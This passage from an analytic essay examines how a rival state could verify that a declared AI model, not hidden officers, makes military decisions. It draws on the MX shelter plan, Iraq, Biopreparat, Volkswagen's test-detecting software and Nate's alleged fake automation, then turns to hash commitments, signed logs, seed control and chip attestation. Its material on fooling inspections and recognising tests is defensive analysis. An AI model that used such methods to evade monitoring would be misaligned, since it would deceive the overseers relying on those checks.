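Two deciders who always agree expose a flaw in the basic definition. Suppose A's launchers fire on an order from either the model or the general staff, and both order them to fire. If the model had ordered a hold, the staff's order would still have launched the interceptors, and vice versa. Neither could have changed the act alone, so by the definition neither decided it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Dahl deliberately avoided asking whether power is a kind of cause, but B can get round the problem by looking at cases where the two would give different orders. The staff could then fire when the model orders a hold, which breaks B's second condition.

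If the staff and the model would agree in every possible situation, B would lose nothing by having the staff decide. But B cannot learn from a record of past agreement that they would always agree. B can test the same weights again next year, whereas the members of a general staff retire and change their minds.

### A human signature on a machine's choice

A state can also hide an AI behind people. For example, a colonel might sign each order and be recorded as the decision-maker, but approve whatever an AI recommends. The colonel then has formal authority while the AI has real authority. This is the reverse of a facade in which officers make the decisions behind a verified model.

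This reversal can happen without anyone planning it. A government can sincerely put an officer in charge and then give the officer too many alerts, too little time and no information except the AI's own summary. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior loses control in this way while keeping every right to intervene. The AI may also write the list of options, so the officer chooses freely among acts that the AI has already selected. Lukes describes a deeper form of power, which shapes what people perceive and want so that they accept their position. An officer who has spent years learning about the battlefield through one system's summaries may sincerely agree with its advice and still contribute very little to the decision.

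A state might set up such a front on purpose if it had promised to keep humans in control but wanted decisions made at machine speed. The United States and China have begun to make such promises.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. The affirmation was a political statement that did not define control or provide for inspection.

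The 2026 talks were broader and less specific. At the White House on 24 September, Xi told President Donald Trump that both sides should maintain human control over AI technologies, according to the state news agency's account in Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again called for human control of AI, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain it.

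Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gave the American account of a military agreement a day later in a television interview. Lawder and Chiacu quote him as saying the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that it should not be autonomous in major military actions. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen noted.

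The wording matters because a state could keep one version of the pledge and break another. The 2024 statement requires human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Bessent's version covers every military decision but requires only human involvement. The officer who approves everything, 600 times a year, would meet Bessent's requirement. Later in the interview, Bessent described the agreement as a rule that no major military operation should start without a human involved, which leaves out smaller operations.

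Inspectors could check involvement more easily than control. A state might show that a launch requires a physical act by a person, such as turning a key or entering a code. To show control, it would also have to show that this person has time to think, sees information that the AI did not select, and can refuse. Planting false recommendations in exercises could help measure this. If officers caught 2 out of 40, that would suggest an *E* of about 5%, and their approval would be weak evidence of control. But the inspected state would choose the officers, and could give them more time than they would have in a real attack. Inspectors would also have to rule out an automatic launch route that bypassed the officers, and neither country is likely to open its nuclear command system far enough for that.

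The pledges also complicate the bargain between A and B. If A promises that humans will control its major military decisions, it cannot give its verified model sole authority over them. It has to keep a human channel, and B's experts cannot examine a president or a general staff the way they examined the model. The two aims are compatible if a launch requires agreement from both a human and the verified model. This would prevent a machine from starting an attack alone and a general from starting one that the model had rejected. But it would also give a machine a veto over the state's own forces, and a government that has promised human control of nuclear weapons may regard that as breaking the promise.

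## What does the MX missile shell game teach?

In 1979 the United States planned to hide 200 MX nuclear missiles among 4,600 desert shelters and still let the Soviet Union count them. The plan became known as a shell game, after the street swindle in which the operator moves a pea among three shells. Like the plan's designers, A has to hide one fact while proving another if it wants to protect its command network and still show B who decides.

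The plan was meant to make US land-based intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) harder to destroy. The United States kept 1,054 of them in fixed silos. Soule and Davison (1979), in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, expected the Soviet Union to be able to destroy more than 90% of them by the early to middle 1980s. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) dates the search for a safer arrangement to the mid-1960s. If the missiles moved secretly among many shelters, an attacker would have to target every shelter to be sure of hitting the missiles.

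### How the plan was meant to work

*The MX Weapon System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, describes the plan in detail. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, concrete tubes under five feet of earth. A transporter 201 feet long, weighing about 1.6 million pounds when loaded, would drive between them carrying either the missile on its launcher or a dummy called a simulator. Its body would hide the exchange at each shelter. If the Air Force feared that the missiles' locations had been discovered, it could move all 200 missiles in about nine hours.

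Sensors can detect a missile by its weight, heat, magnetism, and chemical or nuclear traces. Soule and Davison explain how an earlier version of the plan, with upright shelters, would have dealt with this. Metal rods would match the missile's weight, heat and noise generators would imitate its guidance system, and traces of chemicals would mislead rocket-fuel sensors. Shelters without a missile would draw the same electric current as the others and send signals at random times. Repair crews would visit them too, and behave exactly as they did beside a real missile. Soule and Davison allowed more than $900 million for these measures, but still thought the United States could never completely remove the danger of detection.

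Accounts of the plan give conflicting figures, mostly because the design changed and officials quoted costs in different years' dollars. The original design put the shelters along a closed loop of road, for example, but the Air Force switched to a linear layout in May 1980.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 7,000 feet | Minimum distance between shelters before April 1980 |
| 5,000 feet | Minimum distance after April 1980 |
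| 6,000 feet | Average distance with 23 shelters in each cluster |
| $33.5 billion | Building the system and running it to 2000, in 1978 dollars |
| $33.8 billion | Building it only, in 1980 dollars |
| About $70 billion | Building and running it to 2000, with $700 million of new requirements and expected inflation |
| $34.7 billion | Soule and Davison's larger design, with 310 missiles and 5,500 upright shelters, in 1980 dollars |

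The two figures near $33 billion are different estimates, because the second leaves out running costs. GAO could not check the Air Force's estimates because the supporting data were still internal. Its totals also leave out the nuclear warheads, which another department paid for.

### The arithmetic of hiding

Suppose every Soviet warhead works and destroys one shelter. An attacker who cannot tell the shelters apart destroys, on average, 1/23 of a missile with each warhead, so 1,000 warheads destroy about 43 missiles. To be sure of destroying all 200 missiles, the attacker needs 4,600 warheads. If the locations leak, 200 warheads are enough, so secrecy multiplies the number needed by 23.

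Soule and Davison assumed that 85% of warheads would reach their targets and that 98% of those would destroy the shelter, which gives each warhead about an 83% chance of destroying its target. If 1,000 warheads were aimed at random shelters, they would destroy about 36 missiles. If the attacker knew where the missiles were and aimed two warheads at each, 400 warheads would destroy all but five or six of the 200.

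A leak helps the attacker even if it only rules out some of the empty shelters. If *n* shelters in each cluster could still hold the missile, a working warhead destroys 1/*n* of a missile on average. Ruling out 13 of the 23 shelters in each cluster leaves ten, so 1,000 working warheads destroy about 100 missiles instead of 43. This is why the crews had to perform their routine as carefully at the empty shelters as at the full ones.

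The survival of the force also depended on how many warheads the Soviet Union had, and Washington was unsure of that number. In Soule and Davison's main example, 4,440 Soviet warheads attack 5,500 shelters and destroy about 3,700 of them. The surviving third of the shelters hold about 100 of the 310 missiles, which carry 1,000 warheads. If American intelligence had missed slightly more than 1,000 Soviet warheads, only about 500 American warheads would survive. If it had missed 6,500, fewer than 150 would survive.

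Such an error was possible because the arms treaties of the time limited launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, but not stored missiles. Satellites could count silos but could not see into warehouses. One newspaper had reported a Soviet stockpile of 1,000 spare missiles, though some were older types with a single warhead. As insurance, the United States could have doubled the shelters for another $10 billion to $14 billion.

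In the terms B's inspectors use, the count of Soviet silos could be correct without being complete, since it might not cover everything the Soviet Union could launch. But Soule and Davison saw reasons to doubt the threat from spare missiles. To fire them from improvised pads, the Soviet Union would have needed equipment to raise and aim them, and probably tests and trained crews. American intelligence might have noticed any of these, and a Soviet government caught preparing such a force would have risked a crisis.

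### Counting missiles without finding them

The plan also had to fit SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979 to limit their long-range nuclear forces. Each side would check the other's compliance mainly with its own satellites, so the Soviet Union had to be able to confirm how many missiles were in the desert without learning which shelters held them.

The designers planned to let the Soviet Union count each missile on its way into a cluster of shelters. According to GAO, workers would put the missiles and launchers together in a separate assembly area where satellites could watch. A special vehicle would then take each missile to its cluster along a dedicated road, built for the vehicle's unusual size and weight. To bring the missile in, crews would have to remove a barrier between the road and the cluster, which would leave a mark that satellites could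 see. Inside the cluster, only the transporter could move an assembled launcher, and the transporter was too large and heavy to leave the cluster's roads.

Each shelter would also have two view ports in its roof. At least once a year, crews would dig away the five feet of earth above the ports and remove their covers so that satellites could see inside. The Soviet Union could then check the shelters themselves as well as the traffic into them. Opening the ports might reveal where a missile was that day, but the information would lose its value once crews shuffled the missiles again.

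Officials disagreed about how much of this was necessary. According to Soule and Davison, the Carter administration apparently thought in 1979 that counting missiles at the entrance would not be enough. In 1981, GAO concluded that controlled assembly and entry should prevent the United States from adding missiles undetected. It recommended that the Pentagon reconsider the other features, which cost about $1 billion, and particularly doubted the need for view ports.

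The Pentagon also included them so that the United States could demand the same openness if the Soviet Union later built a similar system. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress, discusses this in *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of its 1981 study of the missile. American negotiators would have to design each procedure with a hypothetical Soviet missile in mind. They would also have to propose some procedures they could give up in bargaining to keep the essential ones. A will face the same problem with B, since A must be ready to give the same access to its own command centre that it demands to B's.

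### How shelters could hide extra missiles

A silo is slow to dig and hard to conceal, so the number of silos limits how many missiles a country can have ready to fire. In the MX plan, the launching equipment travelled with the missile and the shelter was little more than a protective tube. At any given time, 4,400 of the 4,600 shelters would hold no missile, but they would already have roads, power and communications.

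The Office of Technology Assessment warned that if the Soviet Union built a similar system, it could renounce a treaty and quickly drive stockpiled missiles into the empty shelters, a move known as breakout. The Soviets could also secretly add missiles while claiming to obey the treaty. American satellites might have great difficulty finding these missiles once they were inside, because the features that protected the permitted missiles from attack would also hide the extra ones.

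Soule and Davison traced the problem to the factory, since a country could build extra launchers and keep them in ordinary warehouses far from the shelters. A ban on launchers outside the deployment area would make any such launcher a violation, but the other side would still have to find one. They thought the best remedy was to regulate production so that the other side could see how many launchers left the factory, but they doubted that the Soviet Union would accept such close scrutiny.

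The two governments disagreed on what to count. The Soviet Union regarded the shelters as launchers. On that view, building thousands of them would have violated a treaty that banned new fixed launchers. The United States replied that a shelter could not launch anything without the mobile equipment, so only that equipment should count.

### Why the United States dropped the plan

In January 1980, before construction began, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. GAO warned that without limits on warheads, the Soviet Union could build enough to overwhelm the shelters. The layout left room for 11 or 12 more shelters in each cluster, which would bring the total to 6,900, but a determined Soviet build-up would have required more land and more missiles too. In Soule and Davison's most expensive case, with 23,000 Soviet warheads,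 the cost of their design rose from about $35 billion to $63 billion.

The Office of Technology Assessment feared that neither side would be able to stop building. The United States would have to keep adding shelters until they outnumbered the Soviet warheads that threatened them, and the Soviet Union might keep adding warheads until it saw the shelter building stop. In the foreword to *MX Missile Basing* (1981), the agency's director wrote that five ways of basing the missile seemed feasible, but that all had serious drawbacks and none was likely to protect it until near the end of the decade.

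The plan also had opponents across American politics. *MX Deployment*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that critics on the left objected to its cost, its environmental damage and its effect on nuclear stability. Some on the right complained that an arms treaty had dictated the design. People in Nevada and Utah, the Air Force's preferred sites, worried about water. The deployment area would have been about the size of Pennsylvania, although the Air Force intended to fence off only 33 square miles of it.

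President Reagan abandoned the shelters on 2 October 1981. He argued that the Soviet Union could build more missiles as quickly and cheaply as the United States could build shelters. Soule and Davison's figures only partly support him. They estimated that a large Soviet warhead on a new missile would cost up to $8 million, while the American response would cost about $3 million. Smaller warheads on existing missiles would cost the Soviet Union less, which narrowed the gap between the two sides' costs. Soule and Davison also warned that Moscow might pay the higher price if it was determined enough to be able to destroy the missiles.

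DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, a retrospective from a Defense Department information centre, is more favourable, stating that the evaluation of the concept found no negative features. But the shelters never went into service, so nobody learned whether the dummies would have fooled Soviet sensors or whether Soviet officials would have trusted the count. The plan is evidence of how careful designers approached the problem, but much weaker evidence that their solution would have worked.

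### How far the comparison with AI holds

The MX count relied on a gate. Each missile was 71 feet long, weighed 193,000 pounds and had to come in by one road, where a satellite could see it arrive. A can copy an AI model over a cable, and the seal on the approved file does not show B how many other models A has. Inspectors could count chips at a gate, as satellites would have counted missiles, but they would miss decisions made by a general staff, which needs no chips. The best place to look for a gate may be the launcher itself, since every launch order has to reach it, whoever gives the order.

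The Soviet Union would also have had a complete list of places to look. Opening all 4,600 shelters would have shown how many missiles they held. B has no such list of places from which someone could command A's forces, so it could open every room in the declared command centre and still miss an office across the street. Random checks of recorded decisions have the same limit, because they sample only what A has recorded.

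B's evidence can go out of date sooner than the Soviet Union's would have. If the Soviet Union had counted 200 missiles going in and seen no barrier disturbed since, it could have been fairly confident a year later that there were still 200. But if B establishes that the verified model controlled A's launchers this morning, a phone call from the general staff to the launch crews could transfer that control by the afternoon, with no vehicle or broken barrier for a satellite to see.

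A small error also matters more when verifying an AI than when counting missiles. One smuggled missile would have added half a percent to a force of 200, and Soule and Davison thought the plan could tolerate a little uncertainty about Soviet numbers. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the smaller the permitted force, the less cheating it takes to matter. An agreement that only A's verified model will make decisions permits one decision-maker, and a single undeclared one could reverse all the model's orders.

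The dispute over launchers has a close counterpart in AI. A's general staff resembles an empty shelter because it has the radios and obedient crews to take command at short notice, even if it isn't in command now. A might want to declare only the body that makes the decisions, as the United States wanted to count only equipment that could launch. B might want to count every body that could take over, as the Soviet Union wanted to count every shelter. B has the stronger case, since an unused power to overrule the model is still decision authority. But no state can get rid of everyone who might command its forces, so B would need to know what stops each of them from taking command.

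Concealment would also be easier in a facade. The MX dummies had to imitate a missile in every way a sensor might detect, while A's verified model is genuine and doesn't have to imitate anything. The hidden decision-maker might still give A away. A second AI would need connections to radars and launchers, and its operators would need practice, much as spare Soviet missiles would have needed tests and trained crews. If officers made the decisions instead, they would leave fewer unusual traces, because rehearsing for command is already their job.

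The main difference between the MX plan and a facade is consent. The Soviet Union would have known that the dummies existed and how many real missiles moved among them. The plan hid only the location of weapons that the United States had declared, and American officials designed it to comply with the treaty. A facade breaks the agreement because it hides who makes the decisions, which A has promised to show. The nearest MX equivalent would be an undeclared missile in a shelter that was supposed to be empty. A rival who had correctly counted the 200 declared missiles would have no reason to expect another.

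## When has an inspected front hidden the real activity?

The United States never built the MX shelters, so nobody tried to cheat with them. But Iraq, the Soviet Union and Volkswagen hid their real activity behind fronts that outsiders could examine, and American prosecutors say a shopping start-up called Nate did too. None of these fronts was a military AI, but the cases give B some evidence about which checks fail and how facades are discovered.

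### Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

Iraq had joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear material Iraq declared. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne, who later worked on the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, recalls that the agency knew only what it learned on those visits. The press had speculated about secret work for years, but according to the IAEA's own journal, no hard information was available.

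Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The work began in the early 1980s and came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear activities and to accept inspections at any further site a UN commission chose.

The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) describes how Iraq changed its account three times between April and July 1991. On 18 April, Iraq stated that it had nothing to declare. On 27 April, it declared some material and facilities; a United Nations report on the first inspections notes that these were mainly at Tuwaitha. In late June, Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of two other sites and took equipment away, but photographs strengthened the inspectors' suspicion that the equipment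 came from enrichment work. On 7 July, Iraq admitted to a substantial secret programme that had explored four methods of enrichment. On 27 July, it handed over a list of nuclear materials that included more items it had not previously declared.

The July list also confirmed that Iraq had set out to make its own uranium fuel, irradiate it in the IRT-5000 reactor and separate plutonium from it. Only a few kilograms of fuel were involved. But the IAEA had been checking the reactor's declared fuel, and it reported that Iraq had produced and separated plutonium inside facilities the agency inspected. B's inspectors could make the same mistake in A's command centre if they check the verified model every month while officers at the next desk make the decisions.

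Even with the right to go almost anywhere, inspectors needed years to learn the rest. On their sixth inspection, they obtained secret Iraqi progress reports, which led to more questions about weapon design. Later in 1991, they found further evidence of a full weapons development programme at the Al Atheer site, according to another United Nations report. The IAEA said in a statement republished by the Acronym Institute that by December 1998 it had a comprehensive picture of the programme and had dismantled it.

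### From checking declarations to looking for omissions

Before 1991, the IAEA mostly checked whether the material a state declared was still where it should be (correctness), and did much less to check whether the state had declared everything (completeness). The first inspections after the Gulf War had to check both.

In 1997, the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that states can add to their existing agreements. A state that adopts it has to declare more, including some research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples from the surroundings. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from the US national laboratory PNNL, traces the protocol to events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea during the 1990s.

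Iran's record since then suggests that such searches can work, though slowly. MEED's *Tehran gets mixed report* describes an IAEA finding, made weeks after Iran agreed to sign a protocol, that Iran had consistently misled other countries about the scope of its programme. Much later, The Algemeiner's *Damning IAEA Report Spells Out Past Secret Nuclear Activities in Iran* reported that the agency had linked three sites to an undeclared programme dating back decades. The agency was still asking Iran to explain uranium traces it had found years earlier.

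B can look for what A left out, as the IAEA does. But it would lack the IAEA's best tool, laboratory tests that can identify particles from uranium work years later, because a general who overrules a model by telephone leaves no comparable trace.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development and production of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. According to *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999), Soviet leaders did not believe that the United States would be foolish enough to give up its own weapons. In 1973 and 1974, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, formed and funded the organisation later known as Biopreparat.

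From outside, Biopreparat looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The deception extended to staff, including Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who ran one of the institutes. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), the defence ministry offered him a laboratory in 1974 with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists, supposedly for basic research. Its official work was on vaccines and crop protection. Pasechnik realised that he had joined a weapons programme only after the laboratory was running.

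Western governments had suspicions but no proof. The CIA blamed weapons research for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government denied this, but a Russian president later admitted it, according to The Spectator (1993). Pasechnik defected to Britain in late 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat began, and gave the West its first detailed account from inside. The programme was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

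In early 1991, American and British specialists visited four Soviet facilities at Moscow's invitation. The press article *Planning a Plague* reports that they saw telling evidence, including aerosol chambers, while their hosts kept up the cover story. A defector had already told their governments what the buildings were for, an advantage that the inspectors who went to Tuwaitha before the war did not have. The Soviet side still did not admit what it was doing.

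A fuller account came in 1992 from another defector, Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy director. In *Biohazard*, he describes giving American officials their first comprehensive picture of its work. That picture still had a large gap. Alibek told Congress in 1998 (*Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*) that Biopreparat employed over half of the programme's personnel, but Zilinskas considers the part run by the defence ministry larger and more important, and writes that it remained unknown to outsiders. A National Defense University paper adds that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions.

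The defectors could describe laboratories and weapons in detail, but they knew much less about who had ordered the programme and how the military meant to use it. If A is as secretive about its own arrangements, an honest engineer from the command centre might tell B everything about the verified model and wrongly believe that it makes the decisions.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators test a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's diesel cars passed because their software detected the test and switched the emissions controls fully on, then reduced them in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. The EPA says about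 590,000 of these cars, from model years 2009 to 2016, were sold in the United States.

A small university project found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. When California's regulators tested these two cars in their laboratory, the first emitted about half the limit and the second little more than a third. The laboratory test included a cold start and the road tests did not. Cold engines usually pollute more, so the cars should have emitted more in the laboratory than on the road.

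The report did not name the manufacturers, but *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015), published by the researchers' university, later identified both high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. The third car exceeded the limit about tenfold on hilly rural roads but met it on most routes, which made it harder to blame the other cars' emissions on road driving in general. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, the second car averaged six times the limit but stayed within it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. A test under only those conditions would have missed the problem.

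Thiruvengadam (2019), who worked on the study, says that it had a budget of about $69,000 and that luck played a major role. The measurements revealed a problem but not its cause. Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, according to Automotive Fleet's account of a legal complaint. The EPA did not issue its notice of violation until 18 September 2015. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that, according to the EPA, the company had by then admitted installing the software.

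Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, importing the cars with false statements, and obstructing justice by destroying documents (Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). Its plea agreement with the Department of Justice requires the company to hand over records on request, help to produce witnesses, and pay for an independent monitor. Regulators got that access only once they had enough evidence to prosecute.

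Volkswagen's case is the one of the four that most closely resembles an arrangement in which A's model has real authority until a crisis begins. The emissions controls were genuine and worked during every official test. Repeating the test would have produced more good results without showing how much the cars emitted on the road.

### Nate's human workers

Nate sold a mobile app that promised to buy goods from any online shop with one tap. The founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed the purchases. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines typed in the orders.

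The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, also sued. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) describes how Nate allegedly got through its investors' checks. One investor's employee made a successful test purchase, then asked how often a human had to step in. Saniger said the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. Engineers stood by during demonstrations to complete the orders by hand. They also had a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could fill those orders promptly. Saniger allegedly told the automation engineers not to discuss their progress with other employees, most of whom did not know the state of the technology.

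According to these allegations, the deception started by spring 2019 and brought in over $42 million. It began to be exposed in June 2022, when The Information's *‘AI’ Shopping Startup Exaggerated Tech Capabilities to Potential Investors* (2022) cited two people with direct knowledge of Nate's practices. They said that workers had handled a significant portion of the 2021 orders, a weaker claim than prosecutors later made. Nate failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023.

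Some orders went through hours after customers tapped the button, a sign they could have noticed themselves. Saniger had told an investor that the average was ten seconds. When a tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, Nate opened a second call centre in Romania to deal with the backlog and still put investors' orders first, according to CBS News' summary of the indictment.

No court has yet tested the allegations against Saniger. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and is free on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). *The First Real Test*, a June 2026 review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the criminal and civil proceedings as still at an early stage, with pretrial motions due in September and a conference set for 5 November. It calls the case the first of its kind to head for trial instead of a settlement.

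If the allegations are true, Nate is the closest match to a human channel, because people did the work that an AI appeared to do. But Nate allegedly used people because its AI did not work, whereas A would have a working model and prefer not to obey it. Nate's workers also had to process a constant stream of orders, which made them noticeably slow, while a general staff that intervenes twice a year would cause no backlog.

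### What exposed the four

| Case | Time before exposure | First strong evidence | Source of the fuller account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | About ten years | Inspections after defeat in war | Iraq's admissions, secret documents and years of further inspections |
| Biopreparat | About 15 years | A defector in 1989 | A second defector in 1992 |
| Volkswagen | Six model years | Road measurements | The company's admission and guilty plea |
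| Nate (alleged) | About three years | People with inside knowledge, quoted in the press | Prosecutors and regulators citing internal records |

Routine checks of the front exposed none of these deceptions. In two cases, the deceivers could also tell when someone was checking. Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory test, and Nate's staff allegedly recognised investors by their email addresses. The EPA responded to the Volkswagen case by adding evaluations designed to find such software, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). B's inspectors arrive on known dates with A's permission, so A would always recognise an inspection. B would learn more from evidence that A produces without knowing that anyone is measuring it.

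The road tests were evidence of this kind, but they depended on unusually good conditions. Researchers could obtain the cars freely and compare their exhaust with a legal limit. B can't obtain A's air defence system to test it. B can watch how A's forces behave, but to know how they should behave, it would need the verified model's answer based on the same information, some of which only A has.

Insiders revealed the two facades that relied most on people keeping quiet. That is mildly encouraging for B, since a human channel also depends on people, and launch crews may know whose orders they really follow. It is also a reason proposals for AI agreements include whistleblower protection and interviews. But A's secret might involve only a dozen loyal officers, whereas Nate had hundreds of contractors, and Biopreparat employed thousands of people for about 15 years before one senior scientist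 left.

Iraq opened its sites because it had lost a war. A would not sign a bargain on those terms, and B would not need one if it had already defeated A. But rivals have sometimes accepted close inspection without a war. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Like the MX count, this relied on watching a gate, so the inspectors did not need to find out who gave orders inside.

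Governments that discover a facade may also choose not to act on it. Britain and the United States had Pasechnik's account from 1989 but stayed quiet, according to *Planning a Plague*, partly because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev during talks on Germany and nuclear arms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a similar reluctance in arms control generally, where states tend not to demand a special inspection of a suspect with a powerful protector. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation, but a channel that relies on people would not trigger one.

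### Why the cases give no detection rate

The table includes only facades that were discovered, so it can't show whether its four cases are four out of five or four out of four hundred. The durations are unreliable for the same reason, since a front that has lasted forty years and still holds would raise the average but isn't counted. The missing cases are probably also of a different kind. A facade is hardest to discover when it has few insiders, leaves no measurable byproducts and isn't exposed by a lost war, and that describes a human channel in a stable, powerful state.

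Outsiders can also suspect a facade that does not exist. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed that Iraq had revived its hidden weapons programmes, but it then found no revived nuclear programme. Outsiders had missed a real facade before 1991, which made them too ready to believe in another.

So we cannot estimate *q*, the chance of detecting a fake in time, from these cases, and the bargain between A and B depends on it. The cases do suggest that slow detection will be a problem. If, for illustration, every facade had a 10% chance of exposure each year, the chance of exposure would be 10% after one year and 41% after five. It would not pass 50%, the level needed to deter A in the earlier example, until the seventh year. If B stands its forces down in the first year, a defector who exposes the facade in the seventh comes too late to protect B.

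## Can inspectors prove that the verified model made a given decision?

Suppose A's radars pick up an unidentified aircraft near the border at 03:12, and an interceptor shoots it down a minute later. In its log, A attributes the order to the verified model. B can ask A to keep records that would be very hard to fake, and B can then test them soon after the event, because it can't wait years for a defector to confirm or deny A's account.

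### From radar track to order

The first record is A's cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, made before the incident. A makes the commitment with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

When the radar tracks reach the model's computer, A commits to them in the same way and sends B the hash before the model runs. If A could commit to the input afterwards, it could try different inputs until one produced the order it wanted. When the model answers "fire", A commits to that too. Here A has to mix a long random number into the answer before hashing it, because B could otherwise hash the words "fire" and "hold" and see which one matched.

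The computer also signs the answer. A digital signature is a number calculated with a secret key that only one device holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which device produced it. The signed answer goes into a log with the time and the hash of the previous entry. Each entry depends on the one before it, so A can't remove or rewrite an old entry without changing all the later ones. B would detect that change because it already holds the latest hash.

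Many models choose partly at random among likely answers, so the log must also record the random seed, the number from which the computer derives its random choices. Suppose the verified model, given these tracks, orders fire on one run in twenty. If A picks the seed, it can run the model 60 times, with a 95% chance of getting at least one order to fire, and enter that run in the log. B should therefore supply part of the seed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving what a language model produced, derives the seed from a number that the person asking the question provides.

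Some software already keeps similar logs. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to analyse hazards and records the time of every call, along with hashes of the prompt and response. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with companies that fine-tune models for others, tested the effect of removing seals and found that a company could swap the original model undetected if it had no seal, or use data it had never committed to if the training data had none.

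### Proving that a rule decided each case

The idea of proving that an announced rule decided each case comes from a debate about governments and their own citizens. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing an agency's software would not show people that the agency had used it on them. They proposed that the agency commit to its rule in advance, then publish a proof for each decision that this rule, applied to the person's data, gives the announced result. The proof could be zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing except that the statement being proved is true, so the agency could keep the rule and other people's data private.

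Kroll and colleagues called the goal procedural regularity. It is narrower than fairness, since an agency can apply a bad rule consistently. It is also narrower than what B needs, because B must know which order triggered a launch. In one of their examples, the lottery for American diversity visas, a winner can see whether the visa arrives, whereas B can see only that an interceptor flew.

### Asking the chip

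Attestation is the quickest way to test the entry for 03:12. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues describe how the chip could then use a secret key to sign a certificate for each piece of work, stating which model produced which output from which input. If A could never switch secure boot off, the software might also stop A from deleting a certificate or failing to make one.

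All this depends on the security of the chip, which A owns and may have manufactured. Baker and colleagues give reasons to doubt that security. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic about commercial uses. He points to a demonstration in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran agreed code on each other's private data without revealing it. The demonstration used confidential computing, a set of chip features that keep data secret while the chip works on it. But Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on current versions of this technology against a determined United States or China. A and B represent states of that kind.

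### Recording the traffic and repeating the run

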